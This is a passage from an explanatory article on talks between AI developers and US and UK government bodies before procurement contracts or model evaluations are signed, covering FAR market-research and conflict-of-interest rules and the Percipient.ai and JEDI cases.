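# Talks between AI developers and governments before a contract or an evaluation is signed

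## What is discussed before signing, and what can go wrong

Pre-contract dialogue is any exchange of information between a government body and a developer before they sign a contract or an evaluation agreement. In AI, it takes place before agencies buy systems for their own staff and before specialized testing bodies examine whether new models could be used to do serious harm. In both cases, officials need information from the developer, and the developer needs to know what the officials want and how they will use that information.

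Suppose a state agency that handles food aid wants a language model for its caseworkers, who get questions such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. In California, a senior on Social Security benefits may, but a working-age client with no disability may not. The agency knows these rules well, but it has never bought a language model and does not know what to ask for. Several states are now considering purchases like this. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) reported that Florida lawmakers had put an AI system for checking food aid eligibility into the state's 2027 budget. In Riverside County, California, about a dozen public staff are trying out an assistant that fills in benefit forms (Route Fifty, *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery*, 2026).

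An agency that asks only for a chatbot's accuracy before signing may learn less than it expects about how well its staff will perform with the chatbot's help. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions about California's food aid program. Those who worked without help answered 49% correctly. The others saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the accuracy of these suggestions in advance. Suggestions that were 96 to 100% accurate raised the caseworkers' score by 27 percentage points, while those that were 53 to 73% accurate raised it by 8. On the easier questions, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds. On the harder ones, caseworkers reached only 65% even when every suggestion was correct, because they often ignored good advice.

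Nonprofit caseworkers cover many programs and know each one less well than an agency's eligibility staff do, so the agency's own numbers would probably differ. Still, based on the trial, a better question for the developer is how staff's answers change when the model is wrong. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use their chatbot less over time, and Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* links successful adoption to continuing support from the organization. The agency would therefore also want to ask the developer who would provide and pay for that support.

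### From first contact to signature

A competitive purchase usually passes through six stages, though agencies combine or skip some of them.

1. Research. Officials work out what they need and what suppliers can offer. The US term is market research, and federal rules require it.
2. Request for information (RFI). The agency publishes questions to suppliers and commits itself to buy nothing.
3. Demonstration. Suppliers show their products, often in one-on-one meetings.
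4. Draft terms. The agency circulates a draft of its requirements and of the criteria for judging bids, and suppliers comment.
5. Solicitation. The agency formally invites bids or proposals. Europeans call this a tender.
6. Award. The agency picks a supplier and the two sign.

With a direct award, the agency gives the contract to a chosen supplier without competition, so the earlier conversations carry even more weight.

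US officials have often been more cautious in the early stages than they need to be. In January 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a plan for communicating with vendors that lists common misconceptions among its own buyers. One is that they cannot meet a potential bidder alone. HHS says they generally can, as long as no vendor gets preferential treatment. Another is that less communication means fewer protests, the formal complaints that losing bidders bring. HHS says restricting communication will not prevent a protest and might make one more likely. The plan encourages early discussion of whether a commercial product already exists, whether the requirements are feasible, what type of contract would suit and whether the evaluation criteria make sense. Discussing these last topics helps the agency, but it also gives suppliers a chance to influence the criteria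 in their favor.

Evaluations follow no such standard order. The main government testing bodies in the US and Britain are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Much of the interest is in pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its public release. Either side may make the first approach. The parties then have to agree on which version of the model the evaluator will test and for which dangers, and after that on access, including how long it lasts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including UK AISI, had a week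 or less. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

A developer may also want a non-disclosure agreement, limits on which staff see what, and a say in what the evaluator publishes. The two sides may sign a contract or a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation that usually has no legal force. Outsiders seldom learn the terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate evaluation contracts bilaterally, in confidence and case by case, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Unlike a competitive purchase, an evaluation has no losing bidders with a reason to complain about a bad process.

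### What each side knows

The agency in the example has the eligibility rules, the records of past mistakes and a sense of how its caseworkers work in practice. A developer needs all of this to judge whether its model suits the job, but the agency may find it hard to supply. Benefit program manuals can run to thousands of pages, and agencies often scatter their policies across websites that AI systems struggle to read, according to Route Fifty's *How states can prepare to leverage AI for benefits eligibility* (2025). An evaluator brings test methods and outside expertise that can reveal problems that the developer's own testing misses. The developer will also want to know how safely the evaluator stores what it receives.

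The developer, for its part, knows how it trained the model, where the model fails and what changes are coming. Developers guard some of this information far more closely than the rest, partly because trade secret law protects it and partly because an attacker could use it.

A 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires federal agencies that solicit bids for language models to request the acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for feedback and a model card or system card. The card is the developer's published document on a model's abilities, limits and test results. Agencies may also ask about training steps or the results of bias tests. Where practicable, they should avoid requiring vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as the weights, the learned numbers that make the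 model work. The memo concerns political neutrality and factual accuracy and does not bind state agencies, but its list would also work for them. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities need more than these documents, and the taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues describes what deeper access would give them.

| Kind of information, from least to most guarded | What a buyer could learn | What an evaluator could learn |
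|---|---|---|
| Published documentation | Permitted uses, known limits, headline test scores | Which claims to check |
| Ordinary query access | How the model handles the agency's own sample cases | Failures that show up with the safeguards on |
| Internal test results | How the developer tested accuracy or bias, and how sure it is of the scores | Whether its own findings match the developer's, and what the developer missed |
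| Access with safeguards reduced | How much the filters and refusals affect answers; few buyers need this | Dangerous abilities that refusals would otherwise hide |
| Training data details | Whether the data covered the agency's subject | What dangerous knowledge the model may have absorbed |
| Weights | Little that helps in choosing a product | Hidden abilities and internal workings that queries alone may miss |

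The table's order is approximate. For instance, a model card may already summarize the training data, while a full breakdown could reveal methods that competitors would copy. Evaluators rarely get the access listed lower in the table. Brundage and colleagues cite the work of CAISI and UK AISI with Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of deeper access, but also report that outside evaluators rarely or never see training data or a model's internals.

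Buyers of ordinary software also know less than sellers do, but the gap is wider with AI, partly because the product keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who update a model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results, or who switch to a weaker version when demand is high and tell no one. The model an agency saw demonstrated may not be the one its caseworkers use six months later. OMB advises agencies to consider requiring new disclosures whenever a vendor adds AI features, but a buyer can get that term only by raising it before signing.

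Performance also depends heavily on the task. Gosciak and colleagues warn that vendors often base their claims on automated benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that may have little in common with real work. The choice of questions affects scores even within one narrow subject. A chatbot built for Los Angeles caseworkers scored 85% on all the multiple-choice questions in their study and between 76% and 82% on the sets that the caseworkers took. An agency that wants a meaningful figure therefore has to give suppliers its own cases and decide whether they all get the same ones.

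The small number of suppliers is another problem. Jessica Tillipman, who heads the procurement law program at George Washington University, warned in an interview with GovCon Intelligence that market concentration and preferred partnerships can deepen lock-in, where leaving a supplier is impractical. An agency also has fewer answers to compare when it can question only a few developers. Federal agencies commonly buy models through resellers, so they may not be talking to the developer at all. OMB notes that what they can find out then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

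### How the talks can corrupt a decision

US procurement law has the most developed vocabulary for what can go wrong. An organizational conflict of interest exists when a company's other work or interests could bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair competitive advantage, meaning one that comes from access or information other bidders lacked. The regulation on these conflicts has barely changed since the 1960s, according to the law firm Steptoe, so much of the guidance comes from rulings on bid protests, many of them by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog. In January 2025, three federal agencies proposed adding clearer definitions to the regulation. Their proposed rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), covers three types of conflict.

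Unequal access to information arises when the government gives one company information that other potential bidders cannot get and that would help it win. For example, an agency might let one developer study a year of caseworkers' questions during a free pilot, then withhold them from the developer's competitors. Information a company finds through its own market research does not count. An advantage from experience on an earlier contract is not unfair in itself either, and the proposed rule calls it a natural advantage. This distinction will be hard to apply to AI, because a developer that has fine-tuned a model on an agency's records, which means training it further on them, gains both experience and government information, and nobody can easily separate the two. Tillipman names customization and fine-tuning as points where conflicts arise.

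Biased ground rules arise when a company, while working on one government contract, influences the requirements or selection criteria for another and could tilt them in its own favor. For example, a developer hired to plan an agency's caseworker project might specify a response speed that only its own model can reach. This can happen without bad intent. Crowell & Moring's *GAO Ups the Ante on Biased Ground Rules OCIs* (2010) describes a firm that wrote a feasibility study expecting that it might get the work without competition. The agency took about 80% of its requirements from the study, then opened the work to competition and excluded the firm. GAO upheld the exclusion even though nobody had planned a competition when the firm wrote the study.

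The proposed definition covers influence through contract work. It does not seem to cover a developer that suggests the same response speed in an unpaid meeting or in reply to a request for information, although the effect on competitors could be identical. Agencies invite such suggestions when they circulate draft terms. The main protection at that stage is that other suppliers also see the draft and can object.

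A company has impaired objectivity when it has a reason to give the government biased advice or work. This would happen if an agency paid a developer to compare answers from the developer's own model with a rival's. In 2004, GAO found a "classic example" in the Navy's choice of a contractor to evaluate undersea warfare systems made by that contractor or its competitors (Crowell & Moring, *GAO Finds "Classic Example" Of Impaired Objectivity OCI*, 2004). In a later case closer to AI, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency hired Deloitte to study its business processes and recommend improvements, including automation, while Deloitte was also a subcontractor on other work for the agency, according to PubKGroup. JD Supra reports that GAO sustained a rival's protest because the agency had not adequately considered how far Deloitte's subcontract work might affect its advice.

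These definitions concern contractors, so they do not directly cover a government body that tests models, but the same pressures can affect it. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on a company's goodwill for access, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it. A developer that negotiates the scope of its own test helps set the ground rules.

An individual official can also have a personal conflict of interest. The person who drafts the agency's requirements might own shares in a developer or hope for a job there, even if the developer has done nothing wrong. Often the official can simply step aside. In *Guidehouse Inc* (2024), a bidder complained to GAO that a Defense Department employee with a personal conflict had helped to draft a solicitation. GAO denied the protest because the agency had looked into possible bias in the ground rules and concluded that her role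 had not harmed the bidder's chances. But a protester does not always have to prove that bias occurred. In 2006 GAO upheld a complaint against HHS, which had declined to fund a small company's research after a review by panelists who worked for, or had funding from, firms that backed a competing technology. Crowell & Moring's *Proof Of Actual Bias Not Required To Show Conflict Of Interest* (2006) notes that the company had told HHS about the conflict during the review.

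A developer can also acquire a conflict of interest by hiring a government official. If the official who wrote the caseworker requirements joins a developer that then supplies the model, the proposed rule treats this as a likely case of biased ground rules.

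## US federal rules on talking to suppliers, and the Percipient.ai case

Federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), while state agencies follow their own states' laws. The FAR Council rewrote Part 10 of the regulation, which covers market research, in May 2025 as part of the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul. The council consists of the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy, who chairs it, and the heads of the Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA). In *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)*, its regulatory agenda for fall 2025, the council anticipates cutting about 171,000 words from the rules.

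The Council posted the new text online as a model deviation, which agencies can use in place of the official regulation, and agencies had 30 days to put it into force. The Council did not publish the text in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that virtually all agencies have adopted it. Their contracting officers therefore now work from a different text than the one in the official code.

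### What Part 10 requires

Suppose an HHS office expects to spend $2 million on a language model to help its staff answer billing questions from health clinics. The overhauled Part 10, posted as *FAR Overhaul*, requires the office to do market research before it writes new requirements documents. The office must also have done market research before it invites bids worth more than the simplified acquisition threshold, which rose to $350,000 in October 2025. The same rule applies before it places an order above that amount under an existing contract, even without a new competition open to everyone.

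Part 10 lets agencies decide how much research is "appropriate to the circumstances" and requires them to document the results in a way that suits the size and complexity of the purchase. The earlier text, set out in Crowell's *FAR Part 10 Crosswalk*, listed techniques such as calling knowledgeable people in government and industry, reusing another buyer's recent research and publishing formal requests for information. The new text drops the list and lets agencies choose their methods. Contracting officers can still use every technique on the old list, but those who want explicit support for one can no longer cite a line in Part 10 that names it.

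Under the new Part 10, agencies should also engage in "responsible and constructive exchanges with industry". In doing so, they must not give particular firms an unfair competitive advantage or break the procurement integrity rules, which protect bids and the government's evaluation of them.

The first limit forbids only exchanges that promote an unfair advantage for particular firms. Its wording comes from a December 2022 rule that encouraged officials to talk to suppliers. An earlier draft allowed exchanges that promoted "a fair competitive environment", but the Council changed that condition after public comments, according to the Federal Register. An official who meets one developer for an hour and another for 30 minutes has probably not broken the final version, but may have if they give only the first developer a sample of the clinics' questions.

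Officials who stay within these limits get no protection for doing so. During the 2022 rulemaking, a commenter asked the Council to create safe havens from bid protests for contracting officers who talk to industry. The Council created none, and replied in the Federal Register that the rule encourages communication within its limits. It also confirmed that this encouragement extends to technical staff, which is useful for AI because engineers usually know better than the contracting officer what to ask about a model.

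### How much an agency can ask about a model

When agencies do market research, they must not ask suppliers for more than the minimum information needed to make the decisions listed in Part 10. These decisions all concern whether a commercial product could meet the agency's needs, perhaps after a change to the product or the needs. The older version of Part 10 said only that agencies "should not" ask for more than the minimum.

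The rule does not mention AI, so officials have to work out how it applies to questions about a model's training or testing. A sensible test is whether the answer could change the agency's view of which products would work. The table applies this test to the HHS office.

| Request to a developer | Is it likely to fit the minimum? |
|---|---|
| How did the model score on medical billing questions, and how many were there? | Yes. The office can't judge whether the product works without something like this. |
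| Does the training data cover federal billing rules, and up to what date? | Yes, if a short answer will do. Outdated knowledge might mean the product needs modification. |
| List every dataset used in training. | Probably not. The list would reveal a lot about the developer's methods and little about billing. |
| Send the full records of your internal safety tests. | Usually not at this stage. A summary or the model card should be enough to decide whether to look further. |
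| Send us the weights. | No. If the office has to run the model on its own computers, it can ask whether the developer would allow that. |

The ban applies only to market research. When the office invites bids, it can ask for more, and it must request the model card and the other documents on OMB's list. The ban doesn't stop a developer from volunteering information or require it to answer questions, although an agency that gets no answer about accuracy may reasonably consider other suppliers.

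The overhauled Part 12 places a separate restriction on commercial purchases themselves. Agencies can't freely demand information that sellers don't customarily provide about their software. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), the Council proposed an exception in September 2026 for documentation of changes that a supplier makes to commercial software, at government expense, to meet the solicitation. Vendors would have to price any nonstandard documentation. If HHS paid a developer to fine-tune a model on billing questions, the exception would presumably let it require a record of that fine-tuning. The exception would be much less useful to an agency that wanted to know how the developer trained the original model.

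A strict reading of the minimum rule could therefore hurt buyers of AI. A buyer can usually check in a demonstration whether ordinary software has a feature. With a language model, the buyer needs to know how often it fails and on what, and may not know which details matter until an expert has seen the test results. But a loose reading also has drawbacks. Long questionnaires favor large companies with staff to fill them in, and they give sensitive information to an agency that may never buy anything. I expect most officials would do well to ask a few questions about performance on their own task and leave detailed requests for the solicitation.

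### Which products come first

Agencies must buy commercial products and services "to the maximum extent practicable". Part 10 gives an order in which they should consider their options:

1. A commercial product or service on an existing governmentwide contract.
2. A change to the agency's requirements that would let it use such a contract.
3. A commercial product or service from another source.
4. A commercial product or service that the supplier could modify.
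5. A nondevelopmental item, which roughly means something already developed for government use.

At the second step, the HHS office is supposed to consider changing what it wants to fit an existing governmentwide contract before it looks at a commercial model sold elsewhere. A small developer with an excellent billing model but no place on such a contract is therefore considered at the third step, after a general chatbot that the government can already order.

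The law firm Schwabe, which advises Alaska Native corporations and other small contractors, expects the order to make it more important to hold a place on the right contracts, and thinks it may steer buyers away from open competition. The Council argues that using existing contracts first saves the time and expense of creating new ones and avoids duplication. For a product that many agencies use in similar ways, such as a general writing assistant, those savings probably matter more than any loss of competition. They are a weaker reason to use an existing contract for the billing model, because performance depends so heavily on the task.

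In its communication plan, HHS warns its buyers against the misconception that broad participation is too difficult and that an agency is better off with established companies it knows. HHS says the government loses when it limits itself to companies it already works with. An official who follows both the plan and Part 10 has to look widely during research and then give priority to what the government can already order.

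### Exchanges before proposals arrive

Part 15 of the FAR has long had its own rules on early talks for larger purchases that agencies negotiate with bidders. The former section 15.201 encouraged these talks and covered requests for information, which needed no set format. A supplier's response to such a request was not an offer, so the government could not create a contract by accepting it.

Section 15.201 let officials discuss an agency's mission and future needs with anyone at any time. But if they gave a potential bidder specific information about a planned purchase that was needed to prepare a proposal, they had to make that information public as soon as practicable, and no later than the next general release of information. Once the solicitation was out, all exchanges with potential bidders had to go through the contracting officer. The agency could not publish its answer to a supplier's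 question in a way that revealed the supplier's confidential business strategy.

The publication duty lets officials keep talking to suppliers while reducing the advantage one supplier gains from a conversation. If an HHS engineer tells a developer that the office will test every bid on 200 past questions from clinics, the office can publish that fact for everyone, and the first developer keeps a head start of only a few days or weeks. Publication works less well for impressions. After an hour with the engineer, the developer may know which features made him enthusiastic, and a notice won't convey that to its competitors.

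The overhaul moved these provisions to section 15.101, "Early exchanges with industry". In its summary of the new Part 15, GSA describes the text on early exchanges as guidance, and officials should check their own agency's version to see exactly what they must publish. Whether or not that version requires publication, Part 10 still forbids an unfair competitive advantage, and the simplest way to remove one is to give the information to everybody.

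### The Procurement Integrity Act

The second limit in Part 10 comes mainly from the Procurement Integrity Act, a statute that the overhaul can't change. The act's two central bans apply until the government awards the contract. Officials and others who advise the government on a purchase may not knowingly disclose protected information to anyone not authorized to receive it, and other people may not knowingly obtain it.

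The act protects two kinds of information. Contractor bid or proposal information includes costs, labor rates and proprietary techniques that a bidder has submitted in connection with a bid and has not made public. Source selection information is what the government produces to choose a contractor, such as its unpublished plan for evaluating proposals, its rankings and its reviewers' reports. Anyone who breaks either ban in exchange for something of value, or to gain or give a competitive advantage, can go to prison for up to five years. Companies and individuals also face civil fines.

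The bans allow more conversation than many officials assume. A developer may tell officials its own price and methods. The HHS office can say what it needs and ask what a model can do, but it can't pass on a rival's price or show a developer the unpublished scoring plan.

The act gives less protection to a developer that shares secrets very early, because it covers information submitted as part of a bid or in connection with one. A technical briefing a year before any solicitation may not count. Other laws fill part of the gap, including the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. A cautious developer will still mark its slides as confidential and leave out what the agency doesn't need. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process* examines a rule the Council proposed in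 June 2026, which would set out what a contracting officer does about a marking that looks wrong.

### The proposals of 2026

The Council is now turning the model deviations into formal regulations. On June 23, 2026, it proposed moving market research from Part 10 into Part 7, which covers acquisition planning, and leaving Part 10 empty. The Council's stated reason, quoted by Wiley, is that the combination "cements market research as essential to the acquisition planning process". A new section in Part 7 on engagement with industry would encourage agencies to use draft requests for proposals and requests for information. The public had until July 23 to comment.

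A second group of proposals followed on September 18. Wiley reports that one would move the rules on early exchanges from Part 15 to Part 7, alongside the planning rules. This would put nearly all the rules on early talks in one place. It might also help buyers who don't use Part 15's negotiated procedures and may doubt whether its encouragement of early talks applies to them.

None of this appears to be final. By late September, the Council had begun eight of its 12 planned rulemakings, and comments on the second group were open until October 19. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said on November 9 that the overhaul was "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). Agencies will keep using the deviations they have adopted until final rules take effect.

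The final rules may also be less permanent than the old ones. The Council has proposed reviewing provisions that no statute or executive order requires and deciding whether to let them lapse. Schwabe says provisions would come up for renewal after four years, while Wiley refers to a five-year limit in the executive order behind the overhaul. The duty to do market research seems likely to survive because it rests on statutes that Part 10 cites, but details that exist only in the regulation are more likely to lapse.

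### How agencies put the rules into practice

The HHS plan of January 2026 turns the general encouragement to talk to vendors into specific staff duties. Contracting officers decide when, how often and by what means to talk to vendors, act as industry's main contact during all active acquisitions, and document the research. Program managers, who know what the agency needs, are supposed to confer with them "early and often". An industry liaison makes sure that vendors who write to the department get a timely answer.

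For risky, expensive or complex purchases, such as major IT systems, the HHS plan requires the acquisition plan to include a strategy for engaging suppliers. The strategy must include at least one industry day, where officials brief many suppliers together, or a pre-solicitation or pre-proposal conference. HHS expects these events to leave time for a reasonable number of one-on-one conversations. If the contracting officer decides that engagement isn't feasible, the file must contain a written justification. I think this is the most useful part of the plan, because officials have to explain a decision not to talk to suppliers. HHS also encourages its divisions to announce events as early as practicable on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website.

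On June 15, 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) asked for information from companies that could help it manage AI across the department. The notice, reproduced in Govly's *VA Seeks Contractor Support for Enterprise AI Governance and Implementation* (2026), describes a team that would review proposed uses of AI, track compliance with federal rules and manage tools based on language models. The team would also assess the department's existing AI and help it choose where to invest. Companies had eight days to send a capability statement of up to 10 pages.

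The page limit keeps the burden low, in the spirit of the minimum information rule. The eight-day deadline is harder to defend, because it gives enough time to a company that already follows the VA closely, but a newcomer might not see the notice in time. The contractor would also advise the VA on where to invest in AI, which could create an organizational conflict of interest.

The VA asked companies how they would meet an overall draft requirement. Two GSA officials recommended a different approach in guidance that accompanied the new Part 10. They wrote that agencies often make the mistake of treating a request for information as a draft solicitation, which burdens industry. Washington Technology's *Rewrite of market research rules aims to give agencies more flexibility* (2025) reports that they preferred short electronic forms with specific questions because the answers are easier to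 compare. An agency considering a language model might use such a form to ask for the model's score on a stated task, the number of test questions and what happens when the developer replaces the model. A form can miss problems that the agency did not know to ask about, so it works best alongside a few open conversations.

### Three conversations at HHS

The HHS office with the billing questions might talk to suppliers in three ways before it awards a contract.

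In March, a developer offers a private demonstration. The office can accept, bring its engineers and test the model on some typical questions. Officials can explain that clinics wait too long for answers and that the office hopes to buy a tool next year, because this is general information. Other developers that ask for a meeting should get a fair chance at one. Afterward, the office must include what it learned in its market research record. The rule doesn't require minutes, but a short note of the date, the people present and what the officials disclosed would help if a competitor later complained. The office publishes nothing about the developer's confidential methods. If an official revealed something a bidder would need, such as a planned limit on response time, the office should publish it for everyone. It should also publish any sample questions the developer took home.

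In May, the office shares a draft requirement, which it can post on SAM.gov for anyone to comment on. One developer replies that answers should arrive within a second, which suits its own model. The office may accept the suggestion, but it should first ask whether staff need answers that fast, and it would be wise to record why it agreed. It then sends the revised requirement to everybody. If the office had emailed the draft to only one developer, that developer could have started on its bid early or shaped the text without opposition. To fix this, the office would need to publish the draft quickly and give other suppliers enough time to respond.

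The solicitation comes out in July. A week later, the developer from March calls one of the engineers to ask whether the model may run on a cloud service that HHS already uses. The engineer should send the caller to the contracting officer, even if the question seems harmless. If bidders need the answer, the contracting officer publishes it for all of them, usually in a list of questions and answers or an amendment to the solicitation, without revealing the caller's strategy. The file should contain the question and the answer. If the engineer has already answered, he should tell the contracting officer, who can publish what he said. Publication would not be enough if the engineer had revealed a rival's price. He would have disclosed protected information under the Procurement Integrity Act, and the contracting officer would have to consider whether the competition could continue.

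The office can talk to developers at every stage, but less freely as the award approaches. None of these rules guarantees that the agency will seriously consider a developer's product, which was the issue in *Percipient.ai v. United States*.

### Percipient.ai v. United States

Percipient.ai sells Mirage, a computer vision platform that uses AI to find and identify things in images and video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes satellite and other imagery for the US military and intelligence services. For a program called SAFFIRE, it sought a single contractor to build a repository for its visual intelligence data and supply computer vision. Percipient could offer only the computer vision, so it did not bid. In January 2021, NGA awarded the contract to CACI, a large defense contractor.

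Percipient then asked NGA to evaluate Mirage for the computer vision part. The company relied on the statute behind much of Part 10, which requires defense agencies to buy commercial products where practicable and to have their main contractors also use them. According to Percipient, NGA assured the company that CACI would consider Mirage, and NGA later saw a demonstration. Percipient alleged that neither NGA nor CACI properly evaluated Mirage against the program's needs, and that CACI went ahead with developing its own system. In January 2023, Percipient sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears many disputes over federal contracts.

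The government argued that Percipient had no right to sue. The court dismissed the case in 2023, ruling that it fell under a law barring most protests over task orders, the individual orders an agency places under a larger contract. NGA had given CACI its first order together with the main contract.

In June 2024, a divided panel of the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision. The panel held that Percipient was challenging NGA's later failure to follow the law on commercial products, not the order itself. Only an "interested party" can bring such a case, and the panel concluded that a company could qualify without having bid if it offered a commercial product that had a substantial chance of meeting the agency's needs. The panel was worried about enforcement, because a company that wins a contract and plans to build its own system has no reason to complain that the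 agency ignored someone else's product.

At the government's request, the full court reconsidered who counts as an interested party. It set aside the panel's opinion and ruled against Percipient in August 2025, again with dissents. It held that only an actual or prospective bidder qualifies, and only if the award of the contract, or the failure to award it, would affect its direct economic interest. Congress had defined the term this way in an earlier law on bid protests, and the majority saw no sign that Congress meant something broader when it used the term again. Percipient did not qualify because it had not bid for SAFFIRE and was in effect hoping to supply part of CACI's work. The case ended without a decision on whether NGA should have evaluated Mirage.

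I find the majority's reading more natural, since the same phrase covers objections to a solicitation, to an award and to other violations of procurement law, and it would be odd for its meaning to change between them. There is also a practical argument that a large program may use hundreds of commercial components, and agencies would face constant disruption if every unsuccessful supplier could sue while the work was under way. But the panel's worry about enforcement was reasonable, and the ruling does not remove it. Part 10 requires noncommercial contracts above $7.5 million to include a market research clause, under which the main contractor must also look for commercial products. A developer that the contractor ignores is not a party to that contract and can't enforce the clause.

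Developers have more power before the government awards a contract. In 2016, the data software company Palantir challenged an Army solicitation for a battlefield intelligence system before the contract award. Palantir had already told the Army, in answers to requests for information, that it sold a commercial product for the job. The Court of Federal Claims found that the Army had not properly determined whether a commercial product could meet its needs, and it blocked the award until the Army did so. The Federal Circuit upheld the decision in 2018. Palantir was a prospective bidder because it wanted the contract itself, and its answers gave the court a written record of what the Army had known.

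A developer that sells only one component is in a harder position. It can answer the request for information and ask the agency to buy the component separately, or it can join a larger company's bid. If the solicitation still combines the component with other work, a developer that would bid on a separate contract may be able to protest, but generally must do so before bids are due. Once the agency has chosen a contractor, the developer can still ask officials for an evaluation, or complain to the agency's competition advocate or to Congress. After *Percipient*, it will rarely be able to get a court to order the agency to consider its product.

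## US conflict-of-interest rules and the JEDI cloud contract

A company that advises an agency, tests products for it or supplies it may become so close to the agency that it has to stay out of a later competition. Subpart 9.5 of the FAR requires the contracting officer to look for these organizational conflicts of interest as early as possible and to avoid, neutralize or mitigate the significant ones before awarding the contract.

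Under the January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register, the contracting officer would ask the staff who want the product whether any likely bidder has seen useful information that others lack, and would put the same question to suppliers in the first public notice. If contractors helped to plan the purchase, the officer would have to find out who they were and what they did. The officer would need "hard facts", not just suspicion, to exclude a company, a standard that courts already apply.

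### How an agency can deal with a conflict

The proposal describes five main remedies:

1. Avoidance. The agency arranges the work so that no conflict arises. It might ask a contractor for facts but no recommendations, or take advice from several companies.
2. A limit on future contracts. The company does the first job and agrees not to compete for certain later ones. This is a common way to neutralize a conflict, and the limit must end on a set date or after a specific event.
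3. Mitigation. The company may build a firewall, which separates employees who hold sensitive information from those who prepare the bid. It can involve separate offices, restricted computer systems and non-disclosure agreements. Alternatively, the agency can give the information to all bidders, early enough for them to use it, or a subcontractor without a conflict can take over part of the work.
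4. Exclusion. The agency disqualifies the company, after telling it why and letting it respond.
5. Waiver. A senior official decides in writing that the purchase should go ahead anyway, and explains why the other remedies won't work and why the government benefits. Each waiver covers only one contract.

The proposal would also let contracting officers accept some risk of biased advice or work if the benefits of hiring the company outweigh it and the agency can supervise the work closely. They could not accept an unfair competitive advantage on these grounds. This distinction makes sense because biased advice mainly hurts the agency that accepts the risk, while an unfair advantage hurts other bidders, who have no say.

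### The January 2025 proposal

In a December 2022 law, Congress ordered clearer rules, with definitions and examples. Several of the examples in the proposal would apply to AI companies with little change. A contractor might help an agency write rules that will later govern the contractor, as a developer would if it advised on safety requirements for models. It might advise a regulator while working for a company that the regulator oversees. Or it might do research for an agency while a foreign organization that wants the same technology pays some of the contractor's researchers. In another example, a contractor sees a competitor's confidential information while helping to close out old contracts.

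If the contracting officer expected a conflict, bidders would have to disclose relevant interests from the past 12 months, as well as current and planned ones. They would also have to report any conflict that appeared after the award. The officer could rely on bidders' answers unless other information contradicted them. This keeps the officer's job manageable but gives bidders considerable control over what the agency learns.

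The proposal would exempt contracts for commercial products and subcontracts for commercial products or services, a large exemption that would matter for AI. It would cover an agency's direct contracts for commercial services, so whether the rule applies might depend on whether the agency buys a license to run a model or pays for access over the internet. The risk of a conflict is much the same in both cases. Many developers also reach agencies through a reseller or a larger contractor, and the subcontract exemption would often free them from the rule's direct duties. The main contractor would still have to disclose relevant interests involving its planned subcontractors, but only those it knew about.

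None of the proposed changes has taken effect through the FAR overhaul. The proposal would have put the conflict rules in Part 3, but the FAR Council posted a new Part 3 in September 2025 without them. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45* reports that the Council plans to address them in a separate rulemaking, and Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* also describes a policy to come later. Until then, contracting officers have to work from Part 9 and past rulings, which makes the ruling on the Pentagon's JEDI contract especially useful.

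### JEDI and the officials with ties to Amazon

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract would have given one company most of the Defense Department's business in cloud computing (storage and processing power rented over the internet). It could have run for 10 years and cost up to $10 billion. The software company Oracle challenged it in court, partly because three officials had ties to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States* (Bruggink, 2019) gives the fullest account of what the officials did.

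Deap Ubhi left AWS in January 2016 and that August joined the Defense Digital Service, which led the first phase of JEDI. From mid-September 2017 he worked on market research, met vendors and was the contact for questions from industry. More than a year had passed since he left AWS, so his old job did not bar him from the work.

But on October 4 he told AWS that he would return, then spent the month meeting other companies for the department's market research. In late October he argued at a meeting of the project's steering group that the contract should go to a single company. He accepted an offer from AWS on October 27. Four days later he withdrew from JEDI and told his colleagues that Amazon might soon hold further partnership talks with Tablehero, a company he had founded, though those talks had ended in December 2016. He had also falsely assured AWS that an ethics officer had cleared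 him to discuss a job.

The most contentious question in the early planning was how many companies should win the contract. The department published a request for information at the end of October, and Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle argued in response against relying on one supplier. AWS favored a single supplier, saying that one cloud would be more consistent and easier to maintain, and some other respondents also saw advantages in that approach.

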